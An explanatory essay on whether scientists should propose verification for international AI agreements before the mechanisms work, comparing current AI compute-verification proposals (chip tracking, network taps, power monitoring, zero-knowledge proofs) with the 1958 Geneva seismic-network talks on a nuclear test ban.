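# Proposing AI verification before the technology works: setting the agenda or committing too soon

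## What it means to propose verification before it works

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments have done this for decades with satellites, seismometers and inspectors. An agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might limit how much computing anyone may use to train a single model. Most of the tools for verifying AI agreements are still designs or prototypes, and nobody has shown that they would work against a state determined to cheat.

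Scientists who want such an agreement therefore have to decide how much to propose, and when. They can propose a specific mechanism now, such as a device fitted to every data centre that the other side can read. They can propose only the goal and ask for money to look for a mechanism. Or they can wait until somebody has a system that works. Physicists and seismologists faced the same choice over nuclear testing in 1958, when they recommended a worldwide network to monitor underground explosions although they had records of only one such explosion.

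### What counts as verification

Some definitions of verification are broader than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, which would include a company proving to a regulator what it did in a training run. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower sense: determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), written with James McKeon, separates two practices that writers on AI often conflate. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that a single state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, whereas in arms-control verification each state judges whether what it sees of the other fits the restrictions both accepted.

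A verification mechanism is any technical or institutional means of checking compliance with an agreement, such as a sensor, an audit, a right of entry, or legal protection for whistleblowers. A mechanism is immature until someone has shown that it works against a party trying to cheat, at the scale the agreement needs, so even one already on sale can be immature. For example, confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on data that neither shows the other. It already permits some checks, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that its secrecy would survive every state's efforts to break it.

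No mechanism catches everything, so a government also needs an adequacy standard, meaning the amount of undetected cheating it will tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections of suspicious events a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt that government would accept, and no seismologist could have derived it.

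### Goal, claim, mechanism, number

A proposal can contain up to four parts. The goal is the agreement's purpose. The claim is a statement about a party's conduct that is either true or false. The mechanism is how the other parties find out whether the claim is true. The number specifies a quantity, such as the size of a training run or the number of stations or inspections. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" as a separate task from choosing the mechanism.

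The table compares the 1958 network with a recent draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. A control post is a monitoring station in the 1958 network. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

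| | Geneva network, 1958 | Draft AI agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | End nuclear tests | Prevent the premature creation of superintelligence |
| Claim | No party has set off a nuclear explosion | No party has trained a model above the limit |
| Mechanism | Control posts | Tracking of AI chips |
| Number | 160 to 170 posts on land, to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more | Compute thresholds in FLOP |

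Of these parts, a wrong goal wastes the most effort, but the goal is also the easiest to leave loosely defined. Loose definitions cause problems too. The test-ban negotiators of 1958, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), spent their first three weeks arguing about the agenda. They could not agree on the word "discontinuance" in the title of their conference, which the Soviet side took to mean an end to testing and the Western side a suspension.

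Verifying the wrong claim is worse, because everything can appear to be working. Suppose every country keeps its training runs below the threshold and every instrument confirms it. Daley points out that better algorithms could still produce a forbidden capability from a permitted run, and that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computing when they are used, without a new training run.

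A wrong verification mechanism misses cheating, raises false alarms or leaks secrets. This can often be fixed, because several mechanisms can usually test the same claim. If a treaty states the claim separately from the mechanism, the parties can replace one mechanism with another. Numbers are the riskiest part to commit to early, because they look precise, invite bargaining and depend on measurements that later work may revise. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, found that many of the same policies recur but only some of the proposals specify a compute threshold. It is therefore already normal to commit to a mechanism without specifying a number.

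### The test-ban talks and their vocabulary

In 1957, at a United Nations disarmament subcommittee in London, the Soviet Union agreed to a control system with posts on its own territory before any test ban was in place. It also accepted a British suggestion that technical working groups study how to monitor a ban. That September the United States carried out RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada and the first underground nuclear explosion to contain all its radioactive by-products. A Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and recommended a network of control posts. Formal negotiations opened there on 31 October and broke down in January 1962. After further talks in a committee of eighteen nations, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground,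 and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers underground tests as well.

Most of the argument in those years turned on the difference between detection and identification. Detection is noticing that an event happened: the ground shook, and enough stations recorded it. Identification is telling what the event was, an explosion and not an earthquake. About ten earthquakes a day, somewhere in the world, send out waves as large as RAINIER's. A seismometer array that the United States built at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in the early 1960s seemed able to detect a one-kiloton shot from more than 2,000 miles away, yet seismologists did not expect to identify one reliably until it approached five kilotons. On-site inspections were meant to settle the cases in between. (AI has a gap of the same kind. A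 large data centre is hard to hide, but the same chips may be serving customers, running permitted research or training something prohibited.)

Yield is the energy of an explosion, in kilotons of TNT. Magnitude is the size of the seismic signal, on a logarithmic scale, so that one extra unit means a signal ten times larger. Governments care about yield, but a seismometer measures magnitude, and somebody has to convert one into the other. In about 1960 American experts used the formula

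m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. It makes magnitude 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. In 1960 the United States proposed exactly that magnitude as the line above which underground tests would be illegal, and the Soviet Union accepted the line, though the two never settled the rest of the deal. Rock turned out to matter a great deal. A formula published in 1981 for the Nevada site, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, puts magnitude 4.75 at about 10 kilotons. For the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, a 1992 formula (m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y) puts it at 2.5. A treaty with 4.75 written into it would have held Soviet testers to about a quarter of the yield it allowed the Americans.

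### The case for proposing early

Supporters of early proposals argue that verification research takes years, while rival governments are only occasionally and briefly ready to sign agreements. In mid-2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimated that sophisticated on-chip mechanisms would need "a few years" before they covered enough of the world's computing hardware. The expert estimates it collected for hardware checks good enough to use between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". If a crisis pushed two governments into talks, engineers who started work then would probably finish after the talks had ended.

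Something close to this happened in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both superpowers readier to compromise. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, the Americans tried once more for a comprehensive ban but gave up within days, and the two sides had the text of a narrower treaty by the 25th. Seismologists were only then working out how to tell explosions from earthquakes with some reliability, by comparing the waves that pass through the earth's interior with those that spread over its surface (explosions make weak surface waves). Richards and Zavales conclude that monitoring had reached the level Washington asked for in 1963 by the late 1960s. Technical work continued, but apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s, governments did not negotiate a verification system for a comprehensive ban again until 1994. An earlier start on the research might have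 changed the outcome, but that is far from certain, because the same history suggests that Congress would not have backed a comprehensive ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

Proposing verification early can also help attract funding, because funders don't support work on a problem nobody has identified. Agenda-setting, which means getting a problem or goal onto the list of things that funders and officials work on, has to begin with somebody saying what is missing. CSET complained that researchers had proposed few practical mechanisms for AI arms control. It offered several to "jumpstart" the conversation, but admitted that their technical viability needed more study. The United States and the Soviet Union stepped up their work on seismology in about 1960, after the test-ban talks had shown how little seismologists could promise.

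A stronger version of the argument holds that early work on verification changes what governments are willing to discuss. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, predicts that research done now will improve the prospects for later agreements by lowering their cost and easing security concerns about inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* goes further and recommends deliberately building an incomplete verification system, with legal authorities and precedents already in place, so that governments can close the gaps quickly if they find the political will. On this view, even a mechanism that doesn't work yet is useful because it gives diplomats something specific to amend.

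### The case for holding back

A critic can accept all of that and still object to what a half-working proposal does in the meantime. The first worry is that when one design fails in public, legislators will conclude that nobody can verify the agreement at all, because few of them will distinguish a goal from a claim or a mechanism from a number. Opponents can also attack a proposal before it fails. In the test-ban debate they cited decoupling, the weakening of an explosion's seismic signal by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but it was much less clear how far anyone could use it in secret. Daley describes opponents of the ban choosing the assumptions most generous to the cheat and then treating any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. He expects the same treatment for compute thresholds. An immature mechanism is the easiest target for it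 because, by definition, it has untested weaknesses.

Premature commitment means binding oneself to a design, number or position before the evidence can support it. It does harm when the evidence changes, because an early design can also remain in place after the evidence no longer supports it. In 1959 American scientists brought new data from several underground tests to Geneva. The Soviet delegation refused to consider the data, on the ground that the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified the year before. The experts had based that specification on the records of one explosion.

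Proposing verification early has two further drawbacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) favours detailed proposals because they make talks more concrete, but it concedes that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. And if a government first encounters AI verification as a plan to put foreign monitors in its data centres, it may decide that the whole subject is espionage, as Soviet negotiators did about inspections.

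Even so, it is hard to find anyone who wants scientists to keep quiet. Daley, who comes closest to the critics' position on AI, wants joint technical testing before treaty positions harden, in short cycles that allow revision. Daley objects to fixing mechanisms and numbers early, not to naming a goal. The two camps could therefore agree on naming the goal alone, if officials would accept a proposal that went no further. The test-ban talks suggest that officials often won't, and will ask how the goal would be checked. Western negotiators rejected the first Soviet draft treaty partly because it specified no control organisation, and by the end of the talks they were turning down any proposal without a specific control system.

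Waiting has a better record than it first appears to. The 1963 test ban treaty had no verification provisions. It banned the tests that each side could already detect from outside the other's territory and left underground tests, which were harder to detect, for later. As a result, underground testing continued for three decades.

### Who does the proposing

Governments called the 1958 conference of technical experts. President Eisenhower suggested it on 8 April, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted on 9 May. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations, so their sketch of a network became the basis for diplomacy with very little time to reconsider it.

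Most AI proposals start further from power, in unofficial dialogues or open letters. The dialogues bring together experts from rival states who do not speak for their governments. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose Venice statement Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The open letters include the Pacing the Frontier letter, which amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates to 28 July 2026. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither comes with a verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI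 is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, people who propose a bad design have time to withdraw it before any state signs up to it. Governments also have much less reason to listen to them than to the experts at Geneva.

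## AI verification mechanisms and how ready each is

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more than twenty mechanisms for AI verification. Shih and colleagues sort the field into three complementary approaches. Roughly, oversight-based verification depends on people with access, such as inspectors and whistleblowers. Infrastructure-based verification uses equipment in or around the chips that records or restricts what they do. Proof-based verification uses evidence about a computation that a sceptic can test independently. These approaches overlap in practice. For example, a device that copies network traffic is infrastructure, and its records become proof only when someone tests them. An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by what they require of the suspected country, from almost nothing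 to rules about its hardware. That ordering is a fair guide to how hard each method will be to negotiate.

Baker and colleagues set out four things that the mechanisms must together let inspectors establish: that the operator ran the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared machines ran no other sizeable work, and that there is no large group of undeclared chips. They point out that a cheat will target the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it. This makes it hard to judge any mechanism on its own, since even a perfect record of one data centre is of little use if inspectors don't know about a second.

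### Inspectors, chip counts and insiders

Data-centre inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors visit a declared site, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. The count supports the claim that these chips exist and are where their owner declared them to be, but it doesn't show what they compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start immediately if they let each other's inspectors in.

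Between visits, inspectors could check random samples of chips, from the factory to their destruction. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a cheat could divide a large training run among groups of perhaps 5,000 chips. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so it is a good place for inspectors to start counting.

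A cheater would try to keep chips out of the count by smuggling them, diverting them on the way from the factory, or leaving old ones off the declaration. Old chips are a serious problem because many would have shipped before counting began. Baker and colleagues cite a study estimating that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

Manpower also limits inspection. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American chip export controls, already has to check where some chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the bureau in July 2026 as hampered by a small budget and outdated technology. The $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for it would not fully close the gap. So people know how to do inspections, but the United States struggles with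 the simpler task of checking where its own exports end up.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work also need no new technology, and can help with all four jobs, including the search for hidden sites. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal those people are. Secretly running a finished model on a few machines requires very few people, so Baker and colleagues don't expect insiders to expose violations on that scale.

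### Chips that report on themselves

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement, produced by hardware, about where it is or what it has run. To attest its location, a chip exchanges messages with servers around the world, which time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Combining the limits from several servers narrows down the region. Inspectors can then confirm that a chip is, say, in northern Europe without entering the building, but they learn nothing about what it is doing.

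In a location check, each chip signs its replies with a private key stored inside it. A cheat who extracts the key can move the chip and leave another device in the approved place to answer for it. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem, and the industry's record is not reassuring. In 2020, Baker and colleagues report, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. iPhones are much harder to break into than they were in the early 2010s, though, so AI chips may become more secure too. Washington and Beijing also disagree about location checks, but the technical problem would remain even if both governments wanted them.

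The same security features could let a chip sign a certificate of the work it has run. The start-up Lucid Computing is building software of this kind. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the software runs in a protected part of the chip and gives outsiders a yes-or-no answer on whether a specific model is running or whether the chip is being used for training. An open-source project has produced a limited version of such certificates. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests on a model without exposing either side's data, though everyone in that pilot wanted it to work. Baker and colleagues share the UN Scientific Advisory Board's doubts about how well such features would hold up against a state, and they expect the next generation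 of chips to be little better.

Secure testing would also leave open what the tests should be. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI models is at an early stage. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, complains that American institutions write most of the standards for judging whether American firms' models are safe, and that outsiders can't tell who assessed them. A chip can attest that a model passed a test, but China would still have to accept the test.

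Another idea is to build the restriction into the chip, so that there is less to report. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in training frontier models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them explain that factories would stop making chips capable of such training. They would instead make inference-only chips, which could run a finished model to answer requests but would restrict the operations that training needs. Inspectors could then worry less about new chips, but they would still have to account for the millions of training-capable ones already sold.

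### Recording what a data centre does

Verifiers can avoid having to trust a chip by using devices outside it. One such device is the network tap, which copies the traffic passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use network taps. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, explains how two rival states might use them on each other.

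A network tap sits on the link that carries requests into a group of chips and answers out. It turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the data. Only the hashes go to the inspecting country, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers on its own premises. The operator fails the check if the data are missing or don't match the hashes. Otherwise, the sealed computers re-run the sampled work to see whether the declared model produces those outputs from those inputs, a process called recomputation.

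Neither country trusts the other's computers, so there are at least three sealed clusters from different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last. No result is released until all three agree. The operator may also fear that the tap is a spying device, so an optical splitter, little more than fused strands of glass, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits. The operator can then recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

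This design is appealing because the only parts both sides must trust are simple enough to examine under a microscope. Scher and Thiergart had assumed that recomputation would need a data centre that both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order". Cankaya tries to do without one because arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with some extremely simple chips.

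If the system works, it supports the claim that the declared machines ran the declared work and nothing else. A cheater could try to get data past the tap, for example by radio or through the power line. Cankaya doesn't expect anyone to block such leaks completely and aims to keep them below a few kilobits per second, too little for hidden work on any scale. A cheater could also fabricate records of computations that never ran, and Baker and colleagues note that catching these requires further tests.

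Recomputation is also difficult because the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different runs. Computers round off as they add, so a different order of addition changes the last digits. Cankaya proposes that the operator record whatever determines that order: the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has used this information to exactly reproduce outputs from Qwen3 4B, a small language model. A looser method, DiFR, tests statistically whether a given model produced a given answer, without needing every digit to match.

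One reader of the draft objected that exact replay would freeze an operator's whole software stack, slow down honest work and push serious users onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that much inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Training is also harder to verify because the chips exchange far more data than a tap on the outside link would carry. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until somebody can verify training. For now, the method is better suited to showing that a cluster only served customers than that a permitted training run followed its declared recipe.

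Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Some of the parts a treaty would need don't exist yet. The best device for stripping hidden signals out of network traffic is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has made the hard-wired version that would be harder to tamper with. It is also unclear whether simple splitters will work on the fastest links inside a data centre.

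### Power, bandwidth and memory

Power monitoring supports the cruder claim that a data centre did about as much computing as it declared. Sensors log how much electricity the chips draw, and perhaps their temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Analysts then estimate how much electricity the declared jobs should have needed. If the chips drew more than that, or the jobs took suspiciously long, the chips may have been running something else as well.

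The obvious way to cheat is to declare an inefficient version of a permitted job, run it efficiently, and use the spare compute for a prohibited one. To catch this, analysts would have to know how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Even then, small prohibited jobs would fall within the margin of error.

A more ambitious use of the same data is to distinguish training from inference by the pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult against a state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of work looks like. Cankaya reports that Hausenloy and Li have since built an AI inspector that classified work as training or inference, and estimated model size, from readings such as power, memory use and temperature. It is not yet known whether such a classifier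 would work against an operator who disguises one kind of work as the other.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit what the chips can do. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas the text of a conversation is tiny. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside could therefore still serve customers, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. Someone could cheat by running an extra cable or by finding a way to train with less communication, which researchers are already working on for ordinary commercial reasons.

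A machine's memory might already hold a prohibited model before the recording begins, and even a complete record of traffic wouldn't show it. To rule that out, inspectors can fill the whole memory with random data, which no software can compress to make room for anything else. They then ask for randomly chosen pieces of the data, each within a deadline. If every piece comes back correct and on time, the memory had no space for a hidden model.

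A cheating operator could store the random data on a neighbouring server and fetch each piece on request. The deadline is meant to catch this, because reading a machine's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, about ten times as long. Earlier experiments on this principle mostly placed the timing device very close to the memory, in one case on a SIM card inside the same device. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on a data-centre network can tell one server's memory from the next server's, and Amodo's own wiping experiments are at an early stage. Erasure also interrupts work, for tens of minutes if only a cluster's fast memory is wiped and for hours if the disks are included. A clean result holds only until the operator loads something new, so the mechanism is useful mainly together with a tap.

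### Proof without trusted devices

Cryptography may eventually make much of this equipment unnecessary. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on private data and convince another that the result is valid, without revealing the data. With one of these, a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, and no device belonging to the inspectors would have access to the operator's secrets.

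Zero-knowledge proofs take a long time to compute. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model for a text of 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), so one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. These proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proven answer can differ slightly from the chip's. Cankaya treats reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof as an open problem and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when the technology matures.

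### What a random sample can catch

Nobody is going to re-run everything a data centre does, so both recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs depend on sampling. Suppose that a fraction f of the declared segments of work is false. A segment picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n random picks are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

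P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, (0.99)^300 is about 0.05, so P is about 95%. The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are enough whether the operator declared a hundred thousand segments or ten billion. This makes sampling attractive. Rarer cheating takes more checks. If 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of catching one, and inspectors need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

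Cankaya applies this to an imaginary fleet of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day. A hundred chips dedicated to producing zero-knowledge proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day at zkLLM's speed. If every check passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly 5 million requests. Whether that many violations matter depends on what the requests are for, so the two governments would have to settle their adequacy standard before anyone could say how many checks are enough. The estimate also assumes a 13-billion-parameter model. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation.

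The 95% holds only under two conditions, both of which a cheating operator would try to break. The operator must hand over its records, or at least their hashes, before it learns which ones the inspectors will pick. Each check must also detect a false segment every time it examines one. If checks detect only half of the false segments they examine, P drops from 95% to about 78%.

False alarms also make verification harder. If technical faults made one genuine segment in a thousand fail its check, an honest operator would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in every 300 checks. If inspectors treated each failure as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, so they would have to tolerate a few, and some cheating could go undetected. Readers of Cankaya's draft raised this objection most strongly against AI inspectors that judge whether a request had a forbidden purpose, since such judgements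 will often be wrong. Cankaya wants the two sides to test for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them, but the draft doesn't give a procedure.

The formula's most important omission is undeclared chips. Suppose a country declares 200,000 chips and hides another 10,000, then does all its prohibited work on the hidden ones and reports truthfully on the rest. Then f is zero, and so is P, however large n is. Inspectors could re-run every segment of declared work and find nothing wrong. The chance of catching the country is only h, the chance that chip tracking, intelligence or a whistleblower exposes the hidden site. Ten thousand chips running for several months would count as large-scale AI development under Baker and colleagues' definition. When a reader raised the problem, Cankaya agreed that it was very important but left it outside the scope of the design, as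 more a political matter than a technical one.

### How soon the mechanisms could be ready

Scher and Thiergart think that, with enough political will, governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if the need arose very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing tools. But the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first. One approach is the FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors or controls its work. They think engineers could probably design and test one version of it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

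*Verification for International AI Governance* is the most optimistic of the three main assessments, although it starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that verifying rules on AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They divide verification into six layers: features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They could outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the first three layers until research has made substantial progress. They do not estimate in their main findings when that will happen.

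The assessments disagree partly because they address different questions. Some agreement could be verifiable within a few years even if no single device would survive a determined attack, because inspectors and informants can compensate for weak devices. The assessments also differ in how much they expect of access. Scher and Thiergart rely on it heavily, while Daley warns that every extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Daley's warning suggests that states will be least willing to grant access where it would replace a missing tool. This seems right, since rival governments willing to open their data centres to each other would have little need for hashes and sealed computers.

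Engineers have started building these mechanisms since the assessments appeared. Amodo describes its own pilot and a testbed that Lucid runs on racks of Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. This is the developers' own account of work in progress, and it does not report that any system has withstood such an attack. The "few years" estimate also depends on a serious effort, and two companies with racks of test hardware fall far short of that.

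The table sorts the mechanisms by how far they have come. Even those that governments could use now are still immature.

| Stage | Mechanism | Claim it would support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Data-centre inspection and chip counts | Declared chips are where their owner declared them | Needs access; misses undeclared chips |
| Usable now | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any of the claims, including that there are no hidden sites | Unknown reliability |
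| Pilot or early experiment | Network taps with recomputation | Declared machines ran only the declared work | Training is harder to check than inference; false alarms |
| Pilot or early experiment | Confidential model tests and signed work certificates | A specific model ran, or passed a test | Current chips are unlikely to withstand a state |
| Pilot or early experiment | Power monitoring | Total computing matches the declaration | Wasteful or disguised jobs |
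| Pilot or early experiment | Proof of memory erasure | A machine holds nothing hidden at that moment | Nobody has shown that network timing can separate one server's memory from another's |
| Conjecture | Location attestation that a state cannot fake | A chip is in the declared region | Theft of the chip's private key |
| Conjecture | Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | A cluster cannot join a large training run | Extra cables; training methods that need less communication |
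| Conjecture | Zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models | A declared model produced a declared answer | Cost; exact rounding |
| Conjecture | Inference-only chips | New chips cannot efficiently train frontier models | Training-capable chips already sold |

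## How experts designed a seismic network from one explosion, 1958

The scientists who fired RAINIER underground wanted to test weapons without waiting for the wind. In 1956, shots had been held up for as long as three weeks until the wind would carry the fallout somewhere acceptable. The scientists weren't studying detection, and they prepared the test in a hurry and installed few instruments, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based partly on interviews with the Americans involved. But the government announced the date, 19 September 1957, and a number of seismological stations tried to record the explosion at their own expense.

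Stations within about 650 miles detected the explosion, but beyond that only two did, the farther one about 2,350 miles away near Fairbanks, Alaska. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, first gave the maximum detection distance as 250 miles, then corrected the figure after scientists protested. The Alaskan record was still poor evidence for long-range monitoring. Richards and Zavales point out that it shows many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours, so a seismologist who didn't know when to look could easily have missed the explosion. Even investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off took more than two months to find physical proof, in the form of radioactive material.

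### Estimates from a single record

In January 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to work out how a test ban would affect each side's weapons and how well the United States could detect cheating. The panel could consult seismologists but included none.

Accounts of its answer differ. Richards and Zavales give it as 24 inspection stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile teams, which could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel's own report to the National Security Council, now partly declassified, asks for much more: about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate access for mobile teams to any suspicious site, and the right to fly over both countries on certain occasions. The panel assumed about 45 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. Even these would leave about 300 of some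 2,500 earth tremors a year that nobody could positively call earthquakes. (Censors have deleted the size of tremor that these figures refer to.)

Bethe's panel acknowledged that the relationship between seismic signal and yield was "not sufficiently known", and that compressible material around a bomb might weaken the signal well below RAINIER's. Only more nuclear tests could settle these questions, so the panel recommended that any international authority set off nuclear explosions of its own to improve detection. When Bethe presented the findings to the National Security Council, its members spent about 40 minutes on the military effects of a ban and only five on detection.

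Outside the panel, estimates varied even more. Harrison Brown of the California Institute of Technology told a Senate subcommittee that ten stations in the Soviet Union would be enough. Frank Press, a seismologist at the same institute, thought that even a hundred might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more. The subcommittee also sent a questionnaire to seismologists, geophysicists and geologists. Of the 35 who replied, some were sure that stations could detect underground explosions, while others thought it was too early to generalize. Jacobson and Stein trace much of the disagreement over station numbers to the question of how small an explosion the network had to detect, which scientists couldn't settle on their own.

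### Why the technical talks came first

Since 1946 the United States had insisted that a working control system come before any arms agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that technical talks suited the American position because the experts would have to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a ban.

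Eisenhower also needed to respond to a Soviet announcement. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, said it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. The United States was about to begin its own series. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, apparently drafted Eisenhower's letter of 8 April, which proposed a meeting of experts. Dulles doubted that Moscow would accept, but thought the United States would gain either way. If Khrushchev agreed, he would have to accept or reject an effective inspection system, and if he refused, he would look evasive.

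Khrushchev refused at first. He argued that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed to stop testing, and that studying controls beforehand would only cause delay. Eisenhower tried again in a letter of 28 April, calling technical studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible, but the Soviet side understood that a treaty was coming and the experts would deal with the formalities. Khrushchev agreed in May. The State Department had sent the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, and nobody in Washington had worked out what to do if he accepted.

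The two governments therefore sent different kinds of delegation to Geneva. The Soviet one included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. The Americans chose scientists to balance opposing views on a test ban and gave them three fairly junior State Department advisers. Dulles told the scientists to treat the job as purely technical and said he foresaw no need for political guidance. He didn't tell them how small a test the network had to be able to identify, so they had to design it without a standard for what was good enough.

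The conference opened with two days of argument over a Soviet demand for a promise that testing would end if the talks succeeded. The Western side refused. The Soviet delegation then asked for a day's delay, probably to get instructions, and gave way. Scoville, who served on both Bethe's panel and the American delegation, describes this in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*.

### The first-motion test

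American seismologists thought they had one reliable way to tell an earthquake from an explosion, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave to reach any distant station should push the ground up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. If even one station records a clear downward first motion, the event was an earthquake.

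This test can show that an event was an earthquake, but it cannot prove that an event was an explosion. Even if every station records an upward motion, the event may be an earthquake whose downward motions reached only places without seismometers. Scoville concedes that without inspections nobody could positively identify even a large explosion deep underground, because the country responsible could always call it an earthquake.

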